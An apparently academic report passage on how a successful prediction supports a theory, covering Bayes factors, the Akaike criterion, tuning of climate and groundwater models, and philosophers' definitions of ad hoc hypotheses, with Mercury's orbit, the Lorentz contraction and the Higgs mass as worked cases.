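The Bayes factor is the term in the first square brackets. It turns the odds before the evidence into the odds after it.

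A measurement on a continuous scale calls for probability densities, the heights of the probability curves at the measured value. Let y be the reading and σ its standard error. For the theory that predicts exactly 10.0,

p(y | theory) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(y − 10.0)² / 2σ²)

With y = 10.2 and σ = 0.5, this comes to 0.798 × 0.923, or 0.737.

Now let the rival have a free parameter θ, which is the value it predicts, and suppose that before the measurement every θ from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The density for the rival is the average over all these values:

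p(y | rival) = (1/100) × ∫₀¹⁰⁰ 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(y − θ)² / 2σ²) dθ ≈ 1/100

The integral is almost exactly 1 because nearly the whole bell curve lies between 0 and 100. The Bayes factor is 0.737/0.01, or about 74, in favor of the theory.

The rival has the better best fit, 0.798 to 0.737, because θ = 10.2 matches the reading perfectly, but it loses overall because only a small share of its probability was on values near 10.2. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection*, a set of teaching notes for physicists, separates these two effects into two terms. The first compares the best fits and can only favor the model with the extra parameter. The second, called the Ockham factor, compares the range of parameter values that the data still permit with the range allowed beforehand. Here the Ockham factor is σ√(2π)/100, or 0.0125, which easily outweighs the rival's slightly better fit.

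The same calculation applies to the theorist's own constant. If that constant could have put her output anywhere from 0 to 50, and only her choice fixed it at 10.0, the density for her theory is 1/50 and the Bayes factor is 0.02/0.01, or 2. The Bayes factor was 74 before, although her published number and the laboratory's reading are the same in both cases.

| Values the theory allowed beforehand | Values the rival allowed | Reading | Bayes factor for the theory |
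|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 only | 0 to 100 | 10.2 ± 0.5 | 74 |
| 9.5 to 10.5 | 0 to 100 | 10.2 ± 0.5 | 64 |
| 0 to 50 | 0 to 100 | 10.2 ± 0.5 | 2 |
| 10.0 only | 0 to 20 | 10.2 ± 0.5 | 15 |
| 10.0 only | 0 to 100 | 12.0 ± 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 10.0 only | 0 to 100 | 10.2 ± 0.05 | 0.27 |

In the second row, the theorist takes her constant from a separate experiment, just as the pendulum experimenter got g by dropping a ball. That experiment leaves a little uncertainty in her prediction, which weakens the test only slightly. A free parameter weakens a test only to the extent that evidence from outside the test leaves it unrestricted.

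More readings also count against a precise prediction. With an error of 0.5, any reading below 8.5 or above 11.5 favors the rival, so only about 3 per cent of the scale supports the theory. In the last row, the laboratory has improved its instrument tenfold and still finds 10.2. That reading supported the theory at 74 to 1 before, but now counts against it at nearly 4 to 1. Had the better instrument given 10.02, the factor would have risen to about 740. Meehl admired how more precise measurement in physics gives a theory a harder test to pass.

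The fourth row shows a weakness in the method. If the rival's range shrinks from 100 to 20, the factor falls from 74 to 15, and if it grows to 1,000, the factor rises above 700. A theorist can make her theory look better by comparing it with an absurdly vague rival, so she needs a reason for the range she assigns to the rival.

### Mercury's orbit

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, dealt with this difficulty in a case where the theory and its rivals were all actual theories. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, shifts slowly. Seen from the Earth, the shift is 5,599 arcseconds a century, or about a degree and a half. The slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis accounts for about 5,025 arcseconds, and the pull of the other planets accounts for another 531. Newtonian astronomers couldn't explain the remaining 43 or so.

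To explain an extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession, astronomers proposed an undiscovered planet (Vulcan), rings of matter around the Sun, and a slight flattening of the Sun. In 1895 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested that gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2 + ε instead of 2. Each idea had an adjustable quantity, such as Vulcan's mass or the size of ε. An ε of 0.00000016 yields the extra 43 arcseconds, and half that ε would have yielded half as many. General relativity, which Einstein published in 1915, gives 42.9 arcseconds on the values used at the time and has no constant that anyone could adjust to change that result.

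Jefferys and Berger took their data from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed relativity and still argued for rings of matter in 1921. Poor gave the unexplained motion as 41.6 ± 1.4 arcseconds a century. They read the ± 1.4 as a "probable error", following the convention of the period. A probable error of 1.4 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.0. Einstein's value is then 0.65 standard deviations from the measurement, and the probability density of the measurement under relativity is 0.16.

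Jefferys and Berger grouped the adjustable rivals to Einstein's theory into one "fudged" Newtonian theory and had to decide what it predicted before anyone saw the data. They used a bell curve centered on zero for Mercury's unexplained motion, because Newton's law had worked so well that small departures from it seemed more likely than large ones, and the motion could in principle have gone either way. They chose a standard deviation of 50 arcseconds per century because an effect as large as 100 would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. The curve's density at the observed value of 41.6 is 0.0056, which gives a Bayes factor of 28.6 in favor of Einstein's theory.

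Jefferys and Berger admit that the figure of 50 looks arbitrary, so they recalculated the factor for every possible width. It never falls below 27.76, because a narrow curve makes 41.6 an extreme value and a wide one spreads the probability too thinly. They also dropped the bell shape and required only that the curve be symmetric about zero and fall off on both sides. With the curve of this kind most favorable to the fudged theory, the evidence still favors Einstein's theory by 15 to 1.

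This answers the objection about the rival's range as well as anyone could ask, but the curve still has to be centered on zero. A Newtonian who centered it on 41.6 could make it as narrow as she liked and would beat Einstein slightly, by about 1.2 to 1. Jefferys and Berger exclude her because she would be using the measurement to write her prediction. I.e. their result depends on a judgment about what somebody could reasonably have expected without the data, and that is harder to make when the data are old. Astronomers had known about Mercury for decades by 1915. In a blog post, *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017), Mayo cites the statistician Joseph Kadane's view that an event has probability 1 once someone has observed it, and she asks how Bayesians can then treat it as evidence at all. (Whether it matters that a result was known beforehand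 is the subject of a later section.)

A factor of 28.6 also does not settle which theory is true. A sceptic who gave relativity odds of 1 to 100 before seeing the data on Mercury would raise them to about 2 to 7 and still doubt the theory. Jefferys and Berger leave the choice of prior odds to their readers.

### Fitting the noise

The Bayes factor requires a range for every parameter. The Akaike criterion, which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in the 1970s, requires only the number of parameters. It deals with *overfitting*, which happens when a formula is flexible enough to fit the random errors in the data along with the underlying pattern.

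Jefferys and Berger illustrate overfitting with seven measurements that Galileo made in 1608, when he rolled a ball down a slope and off an edge and recorded how far it flew. A quadratic curve passes close to all seven points. A sixth-degree polynomial passes through them exactly, but it becomes useless a short distance beyond them. Pitt and Myung (2002) point out in *When a good fit can be bad* that choosing the formula with the best fit would make sense if measurements had no errors. When measurements do have errors, the formula partly fits noise that will be different in the next set of measurements.

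The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought Akaike's result into the philosophy of science in 1994. They took the aim to be predictive accuracy, meaning how well a fitted curve will do on new data from the same source. The fit to the old data overstates this accuracy, since the same points both set the parameters and grade the result. Akaike showed that, under fairly general conditions, the average overstatement is one unit of log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the data) for each adjustable parameter. For bell-shaped errors of unknown size, the criterion becomes

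AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where n is the number of data points, RSS is the residual sum of squares (the squared distances between the points and the curve, added up) and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The lower score wins.

Suppose a researcher fits two curves to 10 points. A straight line leaves a residual sum of 12, and a sixth-degree polynomial leaves 6. The line has three parameters (the slope, the intercept and the size of the random error), and the polynomial has eight (seven coefficients and the error size).

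- Line: 10 × ln(1.2) + 2 × 3 = 1.8 + 6 = 7.8
- Polynomial: 10 × ln(0.6) + 2 × 8 = −5.1 + 16 = 10.9

The line is preferred even though the polynomial fits twice as well. The polynomial would be preferred only if its residual sum were below 4.4. Forecasters who fit curves to the time horizons of AI systems (the length of task a system can complete) face the same choice between a straight trend and a curved one.

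Ten points are too few for this formula. Statisticians use a corrected version for small samples, which raises the line's score to about 12 and the polynomial's to about 155. Without the correction, a ninth-degree polynomial would rank best, even though it is the worst overfit of all. It passes through all 10 points, so its residual sum is zero, and the logarithm of zero sends its score to minus infinity.

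The Akaike criterion and the Bayes factor can also give very different weight to the same success. In the example of the 10.0 prediction, the laboratory knows its error, so the Akaike score reduces to the squared miss, in units of that error, plus 2k. The theory scores 0.16 and the rival with one free parameter scores 2, which gives the theory the same slight lead whether the rival's parameter could range over 20 units or 1,000. The Bayes factor favors the theory by 15 to 1 if the range is 20 units and by more than 700 to 1 if it is 1,000.

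Navarro (2019), in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, describes a similar dispute in psychology between advocates of Bayes factors and of leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits a model to all the data but one point and scores it on the point left out. She traces the dispute to a disagreement about which prediction problem researchers should try to solve, and asks what choosing a model achieves when everyone knows all the candidates are wrong. The Bayes factor is the more relevant of the two for someone who wants to know how strongly a successful prediction supports a theory, because it depends on what else the theory could have predicted. The Akaike criterion better suits someone who has to forecast the next measurement and doesn't mind whether the formula is true.

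### An elephant with one parameter

Popper and Akaike both count parameters, but a single parameter can make a formula far more flexible than either allows for. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi demonstrated this in 2018 with a short formula that can fit any set of points by adjusting one number, θ. Mother Jones (2018) reproduced his example, a scatterplot in the shape of an elephant, and noted that θ has to be chosen with extreme precision.

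Piantadosi's formula can fit the points because θ has enough digits to encode them all. The formula gets θ from one long number, made by writing the height of each point as a string of eight binary digits and joining the strings end to end. Moving from one point to the next multiplies an angle inside a sine function by a power of two. In binary, this shifts the digits to the left and brings the next point's string to the front, so the formula produces the points in order. Ten points need 80 binary digits, or about 24 decimal digits, and a thousand points need about 2,400 decimal digits, which is more than anyone could measure for a constant in any physical theory.

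The Akaike criterion would penalize this formula for one parameter, but its proof assumes that the fit changes smoothly near the best value, and here even a tiny change in θ greatly alters the fit. The Bayes factor works better. If every string of 80 binary digits is equally likely beforehand, the formula gives any particular set of ten points a probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰, the same probability it would give to points chosen at random.

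Ordinary models differ in the same way, though less dramatically. The blog post *Half of a parameter* compares two models of how quickly people respond in an experiment, each with one free parameter, the average response time. The first model allows any average, including negative ones, while the second allows only positive averages and so rules out half the number line. A parameter's effect depends on how much of the plausible range it lets the theory reach, as the table of Bayes factors above shows for the theorist's constant.

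### Results the theory could not have fitted

Psychologists often support a theory by showing that its curve closely fits the data. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit*, call this a mistake. They argue that before a good fit can raise confidence in a theory, we need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those results, and whether any of them was likely in the first place.

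The 10.0 example shows why all three are necessary. If a constant lets the theory's output range from 0 to 50, the theory could not have fitted a reading of 70. But if the laboratory's error were 40 instead of 0.5, a reading of 10.2 would hardly exclude a true value of 70. And if earlier work had already shown that the value lay between 5 and 15, the theory's inability to fit 70 would not matter. A researcher can do most of the required work before collecting data by running the model over the full range of its parameters and recording every kind of result it produces. If the model can produce every possible result, the experiment cannot support it.

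Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe objected that good fits have helped science, and offered six theories as examples, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler accept those three as good practice but deny that they are counterexamples, because it was clear in each case how the theory limited the results and that the data might have contradicted it. They find flaws in the three psychological examples and conclude that there may be no lasting theory whose early support came from good fits alone. Their reply is persuasive about Kepler. An ellipse has a handful of adjustable quantities and he had many observations of Mars, so most of the observations (every one after the fifth, by Popper's count) could have contradicted his theory.

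### Models of groundwater and climate

Models of the earth have many more adjustable quantities than an ellipse. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes the usual situation in groundwater studies. Hydrologists can measure the water level in wells fairly accurately, but they know much less about the properties of the rock in between, such as how easily water passes through it. So they tune the model's values for these properties until it reproduces the measured levels, a process they call *calibration*.

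Some hydrologists set aside part of the data, calibrate the model on the rest, and call it "verified" if it matches the part they set aside. Oreskes and colleagues object that the match is usually poor and the modellers then adjust the model again, so the second step is just more calibration. They say such a model has "forced empirical adequacy". It agrees with the data because the modellers adjusted it to agree, and each new batch of data requires another adjustment.

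They also worry that even a perfect match could come from wrong assumptions, because different combinations of assumptions can give the same output and two errors can cancel unnoticed. In a simple groundwater model, the water levels depend on the ratio of how much rain soaks in to how easily water flows through the rock. If a modeller doubles both, the levels stay the same, but the water moves twice as fast, along with any poison in it. Water levels measured in wells therefore can't show which version is right, and the difference is crucial to anyone deciding whether a site can safely hold nuclear waste. Errors too small to notice over the decades of records can also grow large over the much longer periods for which the waste stays dangerous.

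Many climate scientists hold that agreement with observations cannot build confidence in a model if they used those observations to tune it. According to Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, this was apparently the consensus in the field, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change echoed it in its Fifth Assessment Report.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl had already argued that the rule is too strict. In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013), they separate two claims that the rule combines. The first is that data cannot both select a value for a parameter and support that value over others. This is plainly wrong, since the purpose of calibration is to select the best-supported value. The second is that data used for calibration cannot also support the general model, which is the formula before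 its parameters are set. The philosopher John Worrall has defended something close to the second claim. Steele and Werndl reject it because Bayes' theorem allows the same data to calibrate the general model and support it.

Werndl, in *Evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, compares two general models of a quantity y that grows with time t, y = mt and y = nt². Let m and n each be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and let the measurements have a standard error of 1. A scientist takes a reading at t = 1 and gets 2, which m = 2 and n = 2 both fit perfectly. The Bayes factor between the general models is 1, so the reading calibrates both without supporting either over the other. She then gets 4 at t = 2 and 6 at t = 3. The value m = 2 fits all three readings perfectly, while the closest fit for the other model is n = 1, which gives 1, 4 and 9. Averaging the likelihood over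 all four values of each parameter now gives a Bayes factor of about 149 in favor of y = mt, so the same readings she used to choose m also support the straight line over the quadratic curve.

So the climate scientists' rule holds only when the free parameters can be adjusted to fit whatever data are collected. If g is a free parameter, for instance, the pendulum formula can fit any single timing, but not every possible set of timings for several lengths of string.

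It is less certain how far this helps real climate models. Much of the tuning concerns aerosols, fine particles in the air that mostly cool the climate by an amount scientists don't know well. A model that warms strongly in response to carbon dioxide can reproduce the twentieth century if the modeller gives it strong aerosol cooling, and one that warms weakly can do so with weak cooling. The temperature record is then little help in choosing between them, just as the wells were no help in choosing between slow and fast groundwater. Steele and Werndl concede that strong claims of confirmation are often unwarranted, because past data may be a poor guide to a future climate and a model that beats one rival may still be worse than others that no one has built. They don't blame the problem on using data twice. In their 2016 paper they also grant that some statistical methods support part of the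 rule. Cross-validation, for instance, scores each version of a model only on data not used to fit it.

One remedy is to check the calibrated model against a different kind of observation. In *Confirmation and Climate Models* (Lloyd and Parker 2009), Elisabeth Lloyd argues that a climate model gains additional support when it fits a second variable as well as the first. A modeller who has adjusted the aerosols to match global temperature may have little freedom left to make the model match rainfall or the temperature of the upper atmosphere. The extra support depends on this lack of freedom, which Roberts and Pashler want modellers to demonstrate.

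Physicists make the same kind of check when they test the predictions that remain after they have adjusted the free parameters. Peebles borrows an example from Peirce, the speed of light. Astronomers can infer it from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and experimenters from electrical measurements in a laboratory. Either method alone only sets the value of a constant. Once one has set it, though, the other could give a different value, so Peebles counts their agreement as evidence that the speed of light is a universal constant.

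Newcomb's altered law of gravity failed a check of this kind. He could choose ε to match Mercury's orbit, but the same value then had to hold for every other orbit. With ε at 0.00000016, the Moon's closest point to the Earth would shift by about 140 arcseconds a century more than under Newton's law. In the early 1900s, the astronomer Ernest Brown calculated the Moon's motion accurately enough to rule out that extra shift.

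## What makes an added assumption ad hoc

Newcomb changed the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016 to fit Mercury's orbit, and nothing else astronomers knew about gravity suggested that value. Scientists call such an assumption ad hoc, Latin for "for this", though they more often use the term for auxiliary assumptions than for changes to a law itself. In this report, an *ad hoc assumption* is an auxiliary assumption that someone adopts to secure a particular result, without independent support. Philosophers have proposed several stricter definitions, which disagree about some of the best-known cases.

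### Three repairs

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the orbit that astronomers calculated from Newton's laws and the pull of the known planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, working separately, kept the laws and gave up the assumption that all the planets were known. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier again proposed an unseen mass, inside Mercury's orbit. Nobody found this planet, Vulcan, and general relativity later explained the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the turning of Mercury's orbit without it.

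The second repair concerns the ether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it by sending light back and forth along two arms at right angles. For an arm of length L that points along the motion, the round trip should take

2L/c × 1/(1 − v²/c²)

and for an arm that points across the motion it should take

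2L/c × 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light and v is the Earth's speed through the ether. The trip along the motion takes slightly longer, so turning the apparatus should have changed how the two beams recombined. Michelson and Morley found no such change. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then proposed that every body moving through the ether shrinks in the direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), which makes the two times equal. At the Earth's orbital speed the shrinkage is about five parts in a billion, and a ruler laid along the arm would shrink with it.

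The third repair was to a prediction of the Higgs mass. Ali Chamseddine and Alain Connes had developed a model in which space-time has a small extra structure at every point, described by a geometry in which the order of multiplication matters. They derived the known particles and forces from the full geometry and predicted a Higgs mass between 160 and 180 GeV. Experiments at the LHC measured 125 GeV. In *Resilience of the Spectral Standard Model* (2012), Chamseddine and Connes traced the error to a second field, σ, which gives mass to a heavy type of neutrino. They wrote that they had "wrongly neglected" this field, which was already in formulas they had published in 2010 but which they had replaced with a constant when they calculated the Higgs mass.

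If σ can vary, it mixes with the Higgs field, and the Higgs mass becomes

m_h = 246 × √(2λ_h × [1 − (λ_hσ)²/(λ_h × λ_σ)]) GeV

Here λ_h and λ_σ are the strengths with which each field acts on itself, and λ_hσ is the strength with which they act on each other. Without mixing, λ_hσ is zero and the square bracket equals 1. With mixing, the bracket lowers the mass by a factor of about 0.78, which happens to be the ratio of 125 to 160. (The new field also changes λ_h, so this is only part of the correction.)

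All three strengths depend on a free parameter n, which sets the size of the neutrino's coupling to the Higgs field relative to the top quark's, and on the unknown energy at which the forces are supposed to unify. Chamseddine and Connes tried unification energies from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ GeV and found that for each one, some value of n gives a Higgs mass of 125.5 GeV. The top quark's mass then comes out a few per cent too low, but they expected a more accurate calculation to reduce this error.

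### Definitions that ask for tests and evidence

Popper called a conjecture ad hoc if it is introduced to explain a particular difficulty and "cannot be tested independently" (quoted in Friederich, Harlander and Karaca, 2014, *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism*). He thought such an addition makes the theory compatible with one more result but predicts nothing new, so the theory forbids less than before.

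His example in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* was the contraction, and it was a poor choice. As Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, recounts, the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that the contraction does have a further consequence. If the two arms have different lengths L₁ and L₂, shrinkage leaves a time difference of

2(L₁ − L₂)/c × 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and this should vary as the Earth's speed through the ether changes over the year. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had looked for the variation in an experiment and had not found it. The contraction on its own, with no accompanying effect on clocks, was therefore testable and false. Popper gave way, though he still held that it was less testable than Einstein's theory.

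None of the three repairs is ad hoc by Popper's definition. Anyone with a telescope could look for Neptune or Vulcan, and σ implies a new particle that somebody could in principle detect.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who developed Popper's ideas, thought that scientists should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a *research programme*. A programme has a hard core that its researchers refuse to give up, a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails, and a positive heuristic, which is roughly a plan for developing the belt. In Lakatos's sense, an added assumption is ad hoc if it makes no new predictions, if nobody has confirmed its new predictions, or if it does not belong to the plan.

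Grünbaum also made confirmation the test, but stressed that an addition's status can change over time. It is ad hoc as long as its independent consequences are unsupported or refuted, and can stop being ad hoc when evidence arrives. On this view, Neptune was ad hoc until astronomers saw it, while Vulcan and the contraction remained ad hoc. The field σ is still ad hoc. *A survey of spectral models of gravity coupled to matter* (2019) puts the mass of its particle at about 10¹² GeV, some seventy million times the energy of the LHC's collisions.

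One difficulty with this approach is that new predictions are easy to generate. Scott (2011), in *Moving Too Fast*, shows how to construct one for any hypothesis H. If a scientist already accepts some testable claim R, however irrelevant to H, she must also accept the statement "either H is false or R is true". That statement and H together entail R, so H now has a testable consequence that it did not have alone. No astronomer would be persuaded by this construction, but it shows that "independently testable" means little until someone specifies which other assumptions may be used in the test.

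Schindler takes a different objection from the philosopher Eric Barnes. A creationist might explain an awkward fossil by saying that God planted it, and then extend this to all fossils. Every fossil found afterwards would seem to be independent support, yet the explanation is as contrived as before. The example is weaker than it looks, because ordinary geology also predicts more fossils, so finding them does not favor the creationist. Schindler's historical point, from the philosopher Jarrett Leplin, is better. The Neptune hypothesis had no independent support before 1846, yet Leplin found no evidence that astronomers then thought it ad hoc or unsound.

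### Definitions that ask for reasons

Leplin's own definition, from 1975, has five conditions, and an addition must meet all of them to be ad hoc:

- It removes a conflict between the theory and an experimental result that arrived after the theory.
- That result is the only evidence for it, and it has no other use in the theory's field and no theoretical support.
- It is consistent with the essential claims of the theory and with other accepted theories.
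- Nobody has sufficient grounds to call it true or to call it false.
- The theory has other problems which, together with this one, suggest that it is not fundamental.

Before Neptune was discovered, the assumption that it existed met every condition in Leplin's definition of ad hoc except the last, since astronomers in 1846 had little reason to think that Newton's mechanics rested on something more fundamental. Schindler objects that if a theory had just one problem, Leplin's definition would allow any repair to it, however arbitrary.

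Scott applies the term "ad hoc" to the act of accepting a hypothesis rather than to the hypothesis itself. Her example is Franciscus Linus, who denied in the 1660s that a vacuum could exist. When mercury in a closed glass tube left an apparently empty space at the top, he said that an invisible material, the funiculus, filled the space and held the mercury up. But the glass might have had tiny holes, or the mercury might have given off a vapor, and nothing Linus knew favored his explanation over these. On Scott's definition, accepting a hypothesis is ad hoc unless the core theory, the new evidence, and the auxiliary assumptions that conflict with neither the evidence nor the hypothesis together entail that the hypothesis is true or highly probable. Scientists may still investigate a guess like Linus's, as long as they don't yet make it part of the theory.

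Scott says that neither Neptune nor Vulcan was ad hoc, because Newton's laws and the observations entail an extra mass in the right place. This is hard to reconcile with her rule that the scientist must delete every assumption in the conflicting set. The failed calculation for Uranus assumed the masses of the Sun and the known planets, as well as the absence of other planets. Without those masses, nobody could have calculated where Neptune was. For Mercury, a slightly flattened Sun would have explained the observations as well as Vulcan did. On a strict reading, both planets were therefore ad hoc.

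For Schindler, an added assumption is ad hoc if it does not cohere with what scientists already believe, meaning that neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it beyond the result that prompted it. The reason can be a causal explanation or a regularity that covers the case, and it need not amount to proof, but it must come from a theory supported by evidence. Newtonian mechanics gave astronomers reason to expect another planet when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. The same reasoning applies to Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain anomalies in Mercury's orbit, so neither assumption was ad hoc by this standard.

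The contraction fails Schindler's test, although Lorentz tried to justify it. In 1895 he suggested that the forces between molecules might travel through the ether as electric forces do, in which case motion would change the shape of solid bodies. He admitted that he had no reason to assume the two kinds of force obeyed the same laws. In 1915 he wrote to Einstein that the contraction would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed this idea more. Schindler takes the letter as evidence that theoretical reasons, not new experiments, stop a hypothesis from being ad hoc, but one physicist's recollection of his own work twenty years later is limited support for such a general claim. Schindler has also surveyed scientists, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*. Elie Zahar, a follower of Lakatos, thought that Lorentz had derived the contraction from the molecular forces, but Schindler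 replies that Lorentz had only made it plausible.

The table shows whether each repair is ad hoc under each definition. Scott herself judges the two planets, and Schindler himself judges Neptune and the contraction. Most of the other verdicts come from applying the definitions as worded.

| An addition is ad hoc if … | Neptune, before 1846 | Vulcan | Contraction, 1895 | Field σ, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
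| nobody can test it independently (Popper) | no | no | no | no |
| nobody has confirmed an independent prediction (Lakatos, Grünbaum) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| it does not belong to the programme's plan (Lakatos) | no | no | disputed | no |
| it meets all five conditions (Leplin) | no | no | yes | no |
| core, remaining assumptions and evidence do not entail it (Scott) | no, but doubtful | no, but doubtful | yes | no |
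| neither theory nor background gives a good reason for it (Schindler) | no | no | yes | no |

Every definition in the table classifies Neptune and Vulcan the same way. Le Verrier proposed them for the same reason, and nobody had the information a definition would have needed to separate them in advance. So knowing whether an assumption is ad hoc is not enough to determine whether it is true.

The field σ seems less ad hoc because Chamseddine and Connes had it in their equations before the Higgs mass was known. One could say that in 2012 they only withdrew a simplification. *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* calls a solution ad hoc if no explanation backs it or if it fails to diagnose the problem. This definition would also favor them, since they found the faulty step. But according to the survey of spectral models, only later papers fully justified treating σ as a field instead of a constant.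 Nothing in the model's geometry determines the value of n, and Chamseddine and Connes chose it to give 125.5 GeV, so the choice of n is ad hoc by Schindler's definition even if the field is not.

Christopher Hunt (2012), in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, thinks the search for a definition is misguided. He concludes that scientists apply the term "ad hoc" according to their individual aesthetic sense, and that the label becomes meaningless if later data can remove it. Scientists do use words like "artificial" and "contrived" when they complain of ad hoc assumptions. Schindler answers that if ad hoc hypotheses were as good as any others, a theorist could patch every failure at will and nobody could object. Hunt's argument from later data is also weak. New evidence can clear a suspect without making the word "suspect" meaningless, and Grünbaum's version of the label works the same way.

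### Was the Higgs mechanism ad hoc?

Physicists have made the same complaint about the Standard Model. Its equations have a symmetry, called gauge invariance, that keeps the calculations consistent. Writing the particles' masses directly into the equations breaks this symmetry. In 1967 Steven Weinberg avoided the problem by using the Higgs mechanism, in which particles acquire mass by interacting with a field that fills all of space.

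Friederich and colleagues collected physicists' objections to the Higgs field. Nobody had observed the Higgs particle before 2012, and it is the only known fundamental particle without spin. In a superconductor, physicists can derive a similar loss of symmetry from the behavior of paired electrons, but in the Standard Model they simply postulate it. One physicist counted 13 adjustable quantities that physicists must set from measurements. If the Standard Model holds up to about 10¹⁹ GeV, two unrelated contributions to the Higgs mass must also cancel to about 34 digits, for no known reason.

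Even so, Friederich and colleagues find that the mechanism does not strictly meet the philosophers' definitions of ad hoc. It predicted a new particle, so it was independently testable. Leplin's definition requires the original theory to predate the awkward result, but physicists knew that electrons have mass long before anyone wrote these equations, and nobody had proposed the massless version as a theory of the real world. Sheldon Glashow's 1961 theory did include masses, which broke the symmetry, but the problem Weinberg solved there was mathematical, not experimental.

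They conclude that the Higgs mechanism was ad hoc in spirit until 4 July 2012, when the LHC teams announced a new particle. They do not count an earlier success, a correct relation between the masses of the W and Z particles and the strengths of their interactions. A Higgs field made of smaller constituents could have given the same relation, so the relation was no evidence for the part of the mechanism that physicists distrusted.

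Schindler disagrees and thinks the Higgs mechanism is still ad hoc, because the particle's discovery in 2012 answered only the complaint that nobody had seen it. In his view, the other complaints are as strong as ever. He compares the mechanism with Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in fixed amounts, which physicists accepted because it fitted the data and then spent decades trying to explain.

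Friederich and colleagues hardly differ from Schindler about the facts, but they ask whether there is independent evidence for the Higgs field, while Schindler asks whether anything else in physics gives a reason to expect it. The evidence matters more for judging what a successful numerical prediction supports. A physicist who now uses the Higgs field to derive a prediction is relying on something that experimenters have detected, even if nobody can explain why it exists. Schindler's question is more useful to someone deciding whether to look for a deeper theory, though a deeper theory may not be tidier. Friederich and colleagues note that supersymmetry, the most studied alternative, would add more than 100 parameters.

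### Added after a failure, or chosen beforehand

Critics who call an assumption ad hoc may mean that someone added it after a prediction failed, or that someone chose it from the start to make a number come out right. Leplin's definition covers only assumptions added after a failure, so it excludes the Higgs mechanism.

In Schindler's example from ancient astronomy, an assumption was chosen from the start to fit the observations. Seen from the Earth, Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the Sun, and Venus never more than 47. In Ptolemy's system, each planet moves on a small circle whose center travels around the Earth, and nothing in the system keeps that center near the Sun. Ptolemaic astronomers therefore stipulated that for these two planets the center always lies on the line from the Earth to the Sun. With this rule, the system always gave the right limits. Copernicus didn't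 need the rule, because a planet whose orbit lies inside the Earth's cannot appear far from the Sun.

Chamseddine and Connes's model has faced both criticisms. They revised it in 2012 after a failure, and by their own account they had first put in the extra structure of space-time by hand. In *Hearing the Shape of the Universe*, Chamseddine (2025) recalls that they used low-energy data to find the right structure, and that early versions needed "ad hoc rules" for how the forces act on quarks. They later classified the possible structures and found that a few general requirements rule out all but a very few. This gives the choice some theoretical support, although they already knew which particles the model had to contain.

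When a theorist adds an assumption to repair a failed prediction, the failure stays on record. Anyone who reads the 2012 paper learns that the original prediction was 160 to 180 GeV and can give the new figure less weight. An assumption chosen beforehand may leave no record of the alternatives, because the theorist publishes only the version that works. Readers then have to ask what the other reasonable choices would have predicted, as with the theorist whose constant could have produced any value from 0 to 50.

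Choosing an assumption beforehand is harmless if the predicted number did not influence the choice. Shaposhnikov and Wetterich, for example, chose a sign to suit the top quark, not the Higgs mass they were predicting.

The record of a failed prediction can also show how a theorist came to repair it. Chamseddine and Connes noticed the importance of σ after other physicists had proposed a field with the same couplings, to solve a problem that a light Higgs causes at high energies. If the LHC had found a Higgs at 170 GeV, they would have had much less reason to recheck their approximation. People look harder for mistakes in calculations that gave the wrong answer, so even a genuine correction is more likely to move a prediction towards the data than away from it.

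### How support reaches the core theory

Neptune and the Higgs field both turned out to exist, so an assumption with no independent support can still be true. But until someone checks the assumption, a correct numerical prediction that rests on it does not support the core theory.

Suppose a core theory T has a probability of 0.50 and needs one auxiliary assumption to yield a number. There are 50 equally plausible candidates for this assumption, and each gives a different value. If T is false, all 50 values are equally likely. A laboratory reports one of these values, and a theorist adopts A, the assumption that yields it. T and A together fit the result exactly. But T alone gave this value a probability of 0.02, the same as its probability if T is false. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the probability of T stays at 0.50. The theorist has learned only that if T is true, A is true too.

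Now suppose that a check using neither T nor the laboratory's value had raised the probability of A to 0.95. The reported value then has a probability of 0.95 if T is true and 0.02 if T is false. The Bayes factor is 47.5, and the probability of T rises to 0.98. The check can also come after the measurement, as long as it doesn't depend on the result.

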